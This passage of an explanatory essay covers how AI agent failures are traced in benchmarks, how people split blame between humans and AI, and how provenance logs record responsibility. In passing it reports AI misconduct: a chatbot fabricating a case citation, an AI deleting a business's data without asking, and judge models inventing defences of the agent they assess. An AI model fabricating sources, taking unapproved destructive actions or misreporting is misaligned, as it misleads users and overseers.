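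Most of the harder cases were inconclusive, often because the agent could not carry out the edited instruction. In one, the web agent was instructed to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, and three of the inconclusive cases became solvable. The best repair in those three cases was to the agent's tools, so an engineer who blamed a step in the log would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

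A successful rerun is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same agent can fail a task once and pass it the next time with no correction at all. On the easier GAIA tasks, the system had originally solved 19 of 45, or 42%. If it had the same chance on every rerun, it would succeed in at least two of three unedited reruns 38% of the time:

$$3 \times 0.42^2 \times 0.58 + 0.42^3 \approx 0.38$$

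That is slightly more than the 35% of suspected mistakes that the reruns "confirmed". The tasks the system failed were presumably harder than average, so luck probably explains less than this calculation suggests, but it could still explain a good deal. The results on the harder sets are more convincing, because the system had solved only 5 of 57 tasks there. At that rate, reruns would confirm about 2% of suspected mistakes by luck alone, compared with the 15% or 16% that Ma and colleagues found.

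The obvious control is to rerun from the same point without the edit. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) bases its whole method on such reruns. It restarts a coding agent from different points in 47 failed runs, each 40 to 100 steps long, to estimate the agent's chance of success from each point. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. It was among the first five steps in four runs and was never the last step.

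The method labels some of these runs a "cliff" and others "erosion". If an agent's chance of success declines gradually over many steps, naming one step as the cause is misleading, however many reruns an engineer does. Reruns also can't prove that recovery was impossible. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the researchers did not see the agent recover from the error.

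### Disagreement over the labels

All of the accuracy figures depend on labels that people wrote, and a model that disagrees with a bad label is counted as wrong. Ma and colleagues went back over 29 of the Who&When cases and thought the label was uncertain in 14. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, the problem lay between two agents. For example, the orchestrator told the web agent to click on a button that did not exist, and the web agent clicked on an unrelated one without mentioning the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step at all. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

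The uncertain labels make a large difference to the scores:

| Model | 15 clear cases | 14 uncertain cases | All 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% | 31% |

I calculated the last column from the other two. The older model looks slightly better across all 29 cases, but the newer one looks better on the clear cases. The samples are too small to establish which model traces failures better, but they show how easily doubtful labels could put two models in the wrong order.

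*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports even greater disagreement. Three hired experts independently reviewed every step of 289 runs of Captain-Agent and Magentic-One and marked any that helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that a step marked by one expert had about a 48% chance of also being marked by a given second expert.

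Part of the reason is that experts have different ideas of what the agents should have done. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will count starting with code as a mistake, while one who would accept either approach will not. Similarly, the associate and the partner in the invented brief might disagree about whether it was wrong to ask a chatbot for the paragraph at all, or only wrong not to check it.

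The paper concludes that models only seemed bad at tracing failures because earlier benchmarks accepted only one right answer. It queries each model three times, ranks the steps by how often the model names them, and compares that ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, six models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 on Magentic-One's runs, while a random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter Captain-Agent runs, the best model scored 0.79 and a random ranking scored 0.31.

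I think this conclusion is half right. GPT-5's results on the clear and uncertain cases suggest that bad labels make models look less capable than they are. But In and colleagues changed the question as well as the scoring. Their experts marked every harmful step and had no shared rule for choosing among them, so some of the disagreement is about which steps count as harmful rather than which step was decisive. The Who&When experts, who had such a rule, initially disagreed about 20% of the time. A model can also do well on the ranking without being able to identify the single correction that would have made the run succeed.

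People agree much more about broader questions. On TraceElephant, before any discussion, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang asked only whether a coding agent had failed through its own fault or because the task was defective, for example because the tests were unreliable. Human agreement was 0.93. The best automated judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run the code, reached 0.83. Weaker models tended to blame the task and invent plausible defences of the agent, which matters if a company uses one AI model to investigate another.

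A label that everyone accepts can still leave out much of what an investigator needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 44 failed runs that it had labelled "incorrect verification". The errors that the verifiers missed had begun in five ways: 16 were wrong decisions, 16 were fabrications, 6 were information garbled between agents, 4 were misread observations and 2 were bad instructions. The study also found that the step people choose as decisive often comes after the false belief first entered a plan or list of facts. Such a label may therefore identify a missed check or a later consequence rather than the origin of the error.

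The same study found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence before the failure that contradicted the error. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failures, no agent acted on it. For these failures, asking who should have caught the error seems more useful than asking where it started.

### Planting a known error

Researchers can avoid arguing over labels by causing the failure deliberately. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, insert an error there, and let the run continue. If it fails, they already know which step to blame. They made 12,326 failed runs this way from 26 existing benchmarks, some of them involving images or video. *AgenTracer* had earlier used a similar technique to make training data for a model that traces failures.

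The researchers know where the error entered because they inserted it, and they know the task could be done because the original run completed it. The human labels could not establish either fact. This method comes close to a controlled experiment on the but-for test.

Inserting an error doesn't remove all doubt about the cause of a failure, since the run might have failed for some other reason. For example, if runs restarted from the step where the error was inserted failed 20% of the time without the error and 80% with it (these figures are invented), about a quarter of the failures with the error would have happened anyway.

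A bigger problem is that planted errors may be unlike real ones. A planted error interrupts a run that was going well, and it is usually the only mistake. Real failures often happen on tasks that the system can't do at all, and they may involve several mistakes, none of which looked strange at the time. The inserted text may also differ in style from the text around it.

Tests with a 2026 model suggest that planted errors are indeed easier to find. *ReCast*, which appeared in October, tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July, on several benchmarks. The paper also presents a tracing method of its own. An open model reads the log, and a small network, trained on failures with known answers, learns which patterns in that model's internal activity mark the responsible step. The table gives the share of failures in which each method found the labelled step:

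| Method | Who&When, Captain-Agent | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One | *Who&When Pro* (planted errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% | 13% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log | 27% | 18% | 15% | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% | 29% | 16% | 64% |
| *ReCast* | 45% | 33% | 36% | 27% | 91% |

Random guessing also scores higher on the planted errors, so those runs must have fewer steps to choose from, which accounts for some of the gap. But that can't explain why reading step by step nearly doubles GPT-5.6 Luna's score on the planted errors and adds only one point on Who&When's Magentic-One runs. Most likely, planted errors tend to look wrong as soon as they appear, while real ones may look wrong only later.

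*ReCast*'s score of 91% is much higher than an engineer should expect on real failures. For that test, the network had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, so it could learn what this kind of planted error looks like. For Who&When and TraceElephant, it trained on a separate collection of runs, and its scores were less than half as high.

*ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use several tools at once, includes real errors so that the tests reflect what actually goes wrong, and planted ones for variety. Some of its harder runs add planted errors after a real one. Combining the two kinds seems the best approach for now, provided that researchers report the two sets of scores separately.

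Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.6 Luna, so some of these scores are probably out of date. But the TraceElephant scores show little sign of rapid progress between 2025 and mid-2026. GPT-5.6 Luna did no better on TraceElephant than GPT-4o had in Chen and colleagues' tests, although the comparison is rough because the two papers set up their tests differently.

The tools may be more useful for making a shortlist of steps. On the Captain-Agent runs in TraceElephant, *ReCast* ranked the labelled step first 36% of the time and in its top five 78% of the time. These runs are so short that five random guesses would often include the labelled step too. Still, a person who has to check only five steps can read them much more carefully.

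### Following an error through the log

Liao and colleagues' rules for separating the source of an error from its consequences came up earlier. They belong to a method called EMFA, which works out how an error travelled through the log. It uses a language model for most of the work and has five stages:

1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer, and compares it with what the task asked for.
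2. It divides the log into smaller tasks and notes which steps used information from which others.
3. It traces that information backwards from the failure, then goes forwards again and marks where an error entered, where a later step passed it on or changed it, and where someone corrected it. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without getting anywhere.
4. It picks up to two suspects from the error's path and up to two from the loops.
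5. It asks the model whether correcting each suspect would have saved the run, and chooses one.

In the invented brief, the method would mark the chatbot's draft as the place where the error entered and the pasting as a step that passed it on. The skipped lookup would be harder to identify, because the method mainly traces how information moved, and skipping a lookup moves no information. The method has some simple checks for required actions that an agent left out, but they work only if someone has written down that the lookup was required.

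EMFA identified the right agent in 74.1% of Who&When's Magentic-One failures and the right step in 32.8%. For the automatically assembled teams, the figures were 66.7% and 50.0%. EMFA was not given the right answers to the tasks. Leaving out the search for loops reduced step accuracy for the automatically assembled teams from 50.0% to 33.3%.

These were the best published scores for steps among the methods that Liao and colleagues compared. The previous best method found the right step in 29.3% of the 58 Magentic-One failures, and the improvement amounts to finding it in two more. That lead is small, given that Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step in seven of the 29 cases they reviewed.

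I am also cautious about EMFA for two other reasons. First, it worked best with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and did worse with three newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A method that really traced causes should usually improve with a better model, so EMFA's prompts may be tuned to GPT-4o. Second, in stage 5 the model only predicts what would have happened, since nothing is rerun. Liao and colleagues point out that the Who&When experts made their labels the same way. This similarity helps EMFA agree with the experts without showing that their labels were right.

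### Runs with hardly any people in them

The failures in these benchmarks come from agents and tools working on set tasks. Chen and colleagues used public test questions and no real users, partly to protect privacy. The closest equivalent to a person with a duty is an agent prompted to check another agent's work.

Fault labels can omit even ordinary software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in almost half of a subset of one benchmark, the scored answer came from the program that runs the agents, not from an agent. If that program stops because a supplier's server rejected a request, but the label names the web agent as the cause, a tracing method gets a point for naming the web agent too.

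Tracing people's errors from logs would be harder still. The chatbot log could show that the associate asked for citations and that the chatbot invented one. It would not contain the firm's written procedure, how much time the associate had, or what the partner believed the associate had done. An engineer can also restart an agent from step 12 as often as the budget allows, but no one can return the associate to the state of mind in which they skipped the lookup, especially after they have faced an angry judge.

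## Experiments on how people blame humans and AI

Researchers study how people assign blame by writing a short story about a mistake, called a vignette. They show two groups of people versions that differ in one detail and compare how much blame each group assigns. If the blame changes with a detail that shouldn't matter, people aren't applying a consistent standard.

People may blame machines too little. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the human can absorb the blame. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, writes that this "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who may have had little control over what happened.

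A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens or whether the operators deserved the blame. Testing the idea requires finding out whether people blame a human more than a machine for the same mistake, and whether they blame a human less when that person had less control.

### Drivers and their cars

The best-known early test, by Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020), used data collected from 2016 to 2019, before ChatGPT. Its stories involved cars with two drivers, each either a human or a machine. The main driver steers, and the second driver watches and steps in if the first makes a mistake. In the most important stories, the main driver stays on course to hit a pedestrian, the second driver fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies, so both drivers have made an error. Participants rated each driver on a scale from 0 to 100.

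| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short story | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short story | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Story in which the car must hit one person or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US | The same kind of article | 2.6 points |

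(The first three studies combine ratings of blame with ratings of how far each driver caused the death.)

Participants blamed the human more every time, but the difference was smallest in the best sample. Studies 4 and 5 had the same design, so the change of participants probably explains most of the fall from 10.7 points to 2.6. The 17-point difference came from online workers in 2017, so it does not measure the general public's bias.

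People also seemed to blame a machine less when it was paired with a human. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver got 57.2 points of blame when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, by about 60 points. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made little difference.

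In the stories where both drivers made a mistake, the human could have prevented the death, so these stories don't test Elish's point about control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) comes closer to testing it. Its participants read about drivers who had become less able to avoid a crash, in some versions because their minds had wandered. They accepted that these drivers were less aware and less able to step in, but still put most of the blame on them. Other studies the paper cites found that people shift the blame to the car or its maker if the driver has no steering wheel, pedals or switch to override the machine.

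People therefore seem to care more about whether someone had the means to step in than about whether that person could realistically have used them. This supports a narrower version of Elish's claim. For example, an associate with an hour to check two hundred citations could have looked up any one of them, and might get little sympathy for not checking them all.

### Radiologists who overruled the AI

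In June 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The participants decided whether each radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. These are the results for the brain bleed:

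| What the participants knew about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and they saw how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance (p = 0.33), so it is unclear whether an AI that made the same mistake helped or hurt the radiologist. An AI that was correct raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by 16.6 percentage points.

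Some of that increase is reasonable. A radiologist who sees a warning has a specific reason to look again, so the harm is easier to foresee. But the strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are right. Bernstein suspects that people think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and says that once people know it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

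The same thing could happen with the citation checkers described earlier. If one citation in 100 is wrong, the best-performing checker that Liu and colleagues tested would raise about 70 warnings per 1,000 citations, and about six would be correct. A lawyer who overruled all 70 would be right about 64 times, but a judge would probably hear about only the six mistakes. To a judge who didn't know the checker's false alarm rate, each mistake would look like reckless disregard of a clear warning.

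A record of the AI's output can therefore shift blame onto the person who overruled it. A radiologist who would otherwise seem to have missed something difficult to see will instead seem to have rejected a correct warning. The record is still true and worth having, but the patient's lawyer will want to show the jury the warning, and the radiologist will need to show them the AI's error rate.

This also gives people a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have good reason to avoid contradicting the AI, since a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then have unnecessary follow-up tests. The equivalent in a law firm would be deleting a real, useful case because a checker couldn't find it. Nobody is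 likely to sanction a lawyer for that, although the client may be worse off.

The same group tested a remedy in an experiment published in March 2026. This time the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, and others read that the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had looked twice.

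This effect is large. It is also slightly odd, because the second radiologist missed the bleed twice. Participants presumably took the extra reading as a sign of care. The two stories differ in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so we can't tell which difference mattered. AJMC (2026), a health-care publication, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the problem too.

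Hospitals and law firms could easily copy the procedure. A review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, also recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, since they may be liable for following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. But once people know that a recorded first reading helps them in court, some will record one without looking properly. Such a record would be no better as evidence than the partner's signature on the invented brief.

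### AI teammates

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loan applications and did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which the researchers think explains the difference.

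This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the effect is strong enough to overcome people's usual tendency to excuse themselves. Their fourth study suggests that the two roughly cancel out:

| Whose responsibility participants judged | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Their own | 45.3 | 55.6 |

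People still blamed themselves less, by 8 to 10 points. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they didn't publicly commit to an analysis plan in advance, but the result was in the same direction in all four.

Other experiments found no such bias, or the opposite one. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one broke the rules, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* swapped the roles of human and AI in a story where one asked for money and the other decided to get it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on the hacker in both versions. In an earlier driving study by Franklin and colleagues, automated drivers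 drew more blame than human ones.

Much of this probably depends on how clearly the story shows who made the mistake. In the lending stories nobody knows, so people assume humans are in charge, whereas in the stories by Meier and colleagues the culprit is obvious. If that is right, good evidence about who did what should make judgments fairer. But participants in the study by Awad and colleagues knew exactly what each driver had done and still blamed the human a little more when both had erred, so clear facts may not remove the bias completely.

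Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, make nearly the opposite claim to Elish's. They argue that because modern AI is hard to see into, blame tends to fall on the AI, which is visible, rather than on the institutions behind it. Their article is an opinion piece and reports no new experiment. The two claims can be reconciled, since in both the organisation that chose and deployed the system escapes blame. At the invented law firm, a partner could blame the chatbot or the associate, and either would draw attention away from the firm's decision to allow so little time for checking.

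### Where the AI's share goes

A court can't make a chatbot pay, so *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what jurors do with the blame they would have given it. The study asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories each. In one story, an editor gives an AI system an author's confidential manuscript, which then leaks. In another, an AI system deletes a business's data without asking first, and the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. This second story is rather like the PocketOS case.

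Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of those who passed a check on their reading, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. Three participants who had started with identical answers about the manuscript went three different ways:

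| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C shifted blame from the company to the author and the editor.

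In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure is based on expecting the company to absorb the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee. If we instead expect everyone's share to grow in proportion, as for participant B, only 27% of answers moved extra blame to the victim or the user. Some of those may be ordinary changes of mind, because the researchers had no comparison group that answered the same question twice.

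Nguyen and colleagues also tested consistency more directly, and found that people were fairly consistent about who deserved more blame but much less consistent about how much. They asked participants whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. A party that met more of these conditions got at least as much fault as one that met fewer in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% expected if the shares were shuffled at random. When a participant gave two parties identical answers, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random.

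In some American states, a victim who bears half the fault gets nothing, so a single percentage point can decide whether they are compensated. After learning of this rule, one participant reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. But only 10 of 258 answers crossed a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that heard about rules without thresholds.

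### Judges, editors and engineers

Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned participants to versions of the vignette, so we can be fairly confident that the AI's flag made those participants harsher. But the 72.9% doesn't predict how often real patients would win, because the participants decided alone, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors, and the vignette gave them facts that the two sides in a real case would dispute. Imaginary cases are still worth using because, as Penn State points out, most malpractice claims settle privately or take years.

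Judges, not juries, decide the sanctions for fabricated citations. They apply a written rule, explain their decisions and can question the lawyer, as Castel did in *Mata*. They also don't need to compare the lawyer with the chatbot, because the lawyer's duty is the same however bad the chatbot's output was. All this should leave less room for bias about humans and machines. But hindsight can still bias judges, and a log showing that a lawyer dismissed a correct warning could influence them as much as it would jurors. For medical cases, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts determine liability in some legal systems, so findings about American jurors may not apply there.

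These experiments are more relevant to bans and university discipline than to retractions, because an editor can retract a paper without blaming anyone. Participants never had to divide blame between two people in the experiments whose story included an AI, as an editor must when choosing between a student who used AI and the professor who supervised.

Engineers often know how many false alarms their tools raise, information that most of Bernstein's jurors lacked. They may also have helped build the system or work for the company that sells it. Experts can also disagree with each other, as those who reviewed the agents' failed runs did. The obvious next experiment is to give judges, editors and engineers the same case file, include the AI's warning in half the copies, and measure how much it changes their verdicts.

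## What a record must contain to trace an error

The lawyer in *Lacey* used three AI tools. A saved copy of his inputs and their outputs would probably have shown in a few minutes which tools, if any, had returned false information. That copy would have been part of the brief's provenance, the record of where each part of an artifact came from and who or what changed it.

Nobody can save everything, so it makes sense to start with what an investigator will need to know. For each step, this includes the inputs and outputs, who or what acted, on whose authority, and which version of any tool ran. For the whole artifact, it includes what people were supposed to check, what they did check, and who approved the result.

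### A log of the invented brief

The law firm's log might look like this. Case X is the one that does not exist. The table uses short names for the documents, but the firm has kept the full text of each.

| No. | Time | Who or what acted | Acting for | Received | Produced | Checks and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Partner | The firm | Client's file | Assignment to write the brief | Required: associate to look up every citation before passing the brief on |
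| 2 | 10:10 | Associate | Partner | The assignment | Prompt P, asking for an argument "with citations" | – |
| 3 | 10:11 | Chatbot, version 4.2 | Associate | Prompt P | Paragraph T, which cites case X | – |
| 4 | 10:30 | Associate | Partner | Draft 1, paragraph T | Draft 2, with T pasted in | – |
| 5 | 16:40 | Partner | The firm | Draft 2 | Signed draft 2 | Approved for filing |
| 6 | 16:45 | Filing program, version 3.0 | Partner | Signed draft 2 | Court's receipt | Done: page format checked |

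To find the origin, look for an entry e whose output contains the error x when its input does not:

$$\text{origin} = \{\, e : x \in \mathrm{out}(e) \ \text{and}\ x \notin \mathrm{in}(e) \,\}$$

Case X appears in draft 2, but it was already in paragraph T, which entry 4 lists as an input. In entry 3, the prompt does not mention case X but the returned paragraph does, so the error entered at that step.

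The missed check is harder to find because skipping a lookup produces no entry. The investigator has to compare two lists:

$$\text{missed checks} = \text{required checks} \setminus \text{completed checks}$$

Entry 1 required a lookup of every citation, but the only completed check was of the page format, so the lookup is missing. An investigator can find a missing check this way only if somebody wrote down the requirement. The partner's duty to check the brief, for example, comes from Rule 11 and is not in the log, so an investigator who relied on the log alone would overlook it.

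Entry 5 records the partner's approval of draft 2. Entry 6 records that the same draft was sent to the court, so the partner cannot say that somebody added the paragraph after the approval.

### Removing one field at a time

Each kind of information in the log is there for a reason, and we can see the reason by deleting it:

| If the firm had not recorded | Nobody could tell from the log |
|---|---|
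| What each step received | Whether the chatbot introduced case X or copied it from something the associate gave it |
| What each step produced | Whether case X was in the chatbot's paragraph or the associate added it later |
| Who or what acted | Whether a person or a model wrote paragraph T |
| For whom they acted | Who was using the chatbot, and on whose instructions |
| The chatbot's version | Which model to test again, and which other briefs might have the same problem |
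| Required checks | Whether looking up the citations was anyone's job |
| Completed checks | Whether anyone looked them up |
| Approvals | Who released the brief for filing |
| Times | How long the associate had for the lookup before the partner signed |

The inputs are easy to neglect, but leaving them out did the most to impair Chen and colleagues' tracing model when it had to find the responsible step. A law firm may be unable to record them all, because besides the user's prompt, a chatbot usually receives standing instructions from its developer, and perhaps search results, that the user may never see. Entry 3 therefore shows only that the chatbot product introduced case X. The investigator would need the developer's log to find out whether the model invented the case or a search tool returned it.

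### Connecting the entries

The table above is easy to search because it has six rows. A real project may have thousands, spread over several programs, and those programs need a common way to describe how the entries relate. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013.

W3C's *PROV-DM*, the central document of the PROV standard, describes provenance using three kinds of thing. An entity is something that exists, such as a prompt or a draft. An activity is something that happened, such as pasting a paragraph. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or its result. PROV uses "agent" more broadly than AI developers do, since a PROV agent can be a person, an organisation or any piece of software.

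The links between them have standard names:

| PROV link | Example from the brief |
|---|---|
| Used | The pasting used paragraph T |
| Was generated by | Paragraph T was generated by the chatbot's drafting |
| Was derived from | Draft 2 was derived from draft 1 and paragraph T |
| Was associated with | The drafting was associated with the chatbot |
| Was attributed to | Paragraph T was attributed to the chatbot |
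| Acted on behalf of | The chatbot acted on behalf of the associate, who acted on behalf of the partner |

The links form a graph that a program can follow in either direction. Going backwards from the filed brief, the program reaches draft 2, paragraph T, the chatbot's drafting and the associate's prompt. The documentation for prov, a Python library that implements the standard, gives a similar example of finding the source files that went into a report. Going forwards from paragraph T, the program would find any other briefs that somebody had pasted it into, which the firm also has to correct.

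PROV's weak idea of responsibility is useful here because the graph can attribute paragraph T to the chatbot without implying that a judge could hold the chatbot accountable. An investigator follows the "acted on behalf of" links to the associate and the partner to find somebody a judge could hold accountable.

However, these links describe only what happened, so they don't include the skipped lookup. To find it, the firm would have to add its written procedure to the graph as an entity and compare it with the recorded activities, as we did with the two lists.

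### Adding prompts and model calls

The original PROV standard has no special terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as one kind of PROV agent, and each tool use or model call as an activity. The record of a model call includes the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. Each tool run is linked to the model calls that informed it. Ordinary programs and their data go into the same graph, so an investigator can follow an error from a sensor through a prompt to a model's response.

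Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which builds a part layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics simulation predicts the results of several possible settings for the next layer, and another program scores the predictions. An AI agent running on GPT-4o then chooses a setting. The agent takes its earlier choices into account, so one bad choice can affect the rest of the print.

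Souza and colleagues show five queries on this graph. An engineer who notices a strange choice at layer 2 can retrieve the scores the agent had to choose from, the exact prompt and the response. The engineer can also trace the choice back to the first sensor reading, or forwards to every later layer it affected.

The researchers tested the queries only on a workflow that imitates the printing system, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They showed that software can record the links and follow them, but they did not measure how often engineers using the graph found the true cause of an error. The search also begins after somebody has noticed a faulty decision, and it ends with documents that somebody has to read. Similarly, the graph of the brief would lead an investigator to paragraph T, but the investigator would still have to discover that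 case X is fake.

### What happened, what depended on it, and what supports it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on recording what AI agents do. They divide the records into three layers, each of which adds something that the one before it lacks:

| Layer | What it contains | Example from the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Structured log | Events, in order | The chatbot returned paragraph T at 10:11 |
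| Execution graph | Which steps and documents depended on which | Draft 2 depended on paragraph T |
| Claim-support graph | Whether the evidence supports each claim | Nothing supports the claim that cites case X |

A log is enough to reconstruct a run, but it is poor evidence of which inputs affected the output. Suppose the associate had attached ten old briefs to the prompt. The log would list all ten, even if the chatbot would have written the same paragraph without nine of them. To find out which brief mattered, somebody would have to remove each one in turn and rerun the chatbot, or test its influence in some other way.

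Dependence and support are also different. Paragraph T strongly influenced draft 2 but gave it no support. Wang and colleagues make the same point about an AI agent's stored memory, where a false note can cause an action without justifying it.

They also classify each link by how it got into the record. Software logs an "instrumented" link as the event happens. A person or a model works out an "inferred" link afterwards. The AI agent reports a "declared" link, for example by citing a source, and this is the weakest kind. The chatbot's citation of case X was a declared link to something that did not exist. A model's account of its own reasoning is also a declared link, which is another reason to doubt the Replit and Cursor agents' confessions. Responsibility for a failure is always an inferred link, because no log can contain the run that would have happened without the mistake.

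Wang and colleagues recommend that a company auditing its AI agents log each step and spend the rest of its budget on the ability to rerun the agent and on a consistent procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim. More detailed logs would provide neither. This seems right for AI agents, but a law firm reviewing an associate's work can't rerun a person, so it would do better to spend most of the money on linking claims to their sources.

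For the invented brief, such links could be as simple as this:

| Claim in the brief | Source cited | Passage saved from the source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late seller must return the deposit | Real case A | A paragraph that says so | Supported |
| A late seller also owes lost profits | Case X | None | No source exists |
| The buyer did not have to give notice | Real case B | A paragraph about a different kind of contract | Cited but not supported |

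A search for the case name would catch the second problem but miss the third, which is common in court, as Demir's count showed. The saved passage lets the partner judge the claim by reading one paragraph, and it also makes fault easier to assign. If the associate saved a passage that plainly didn't support the claim, they either misread it or didn't read it. If nobody saved a passage, there is no sign that anyone had a source.

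The complete chain is still a research goal. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that tests the whole chain, from the evidence through tool calls and stored memory to the final answer and any repair. They also note that one run can have several defensible dependency graphs, because people disagree about how finely to divide the run and whether an unnecessary input counts. A score against a single "correct" graph would therefore partly measure agreement between the people who labelled it, as happened in the experiments on tracing failures.

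### Making changes detectable

A firm that expects a fine has a motive to add a lookup to its log after the event. A tamper-evident log makes later changes or deletions detectable. A hash chain is a simple way to build one.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that produces the same code. In a hash chain, the program calculates the code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

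$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, h<sub>i</sub> is the resulting code, and ‖ joins the two texts. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting word instead.

Suppose somebody at the firm edits entry 4 to add "all citations looked up". Anyone who recalculates h<sub>4</sub> will get a different code from the stored one. If the editor also replaces h<sub>4</sub>, h<sub>5</sub> will no longer match, because the program calculated it from the old h<sub>4</sub>. To hide the change, the editor would have to replace every code from entry 4 to the end.

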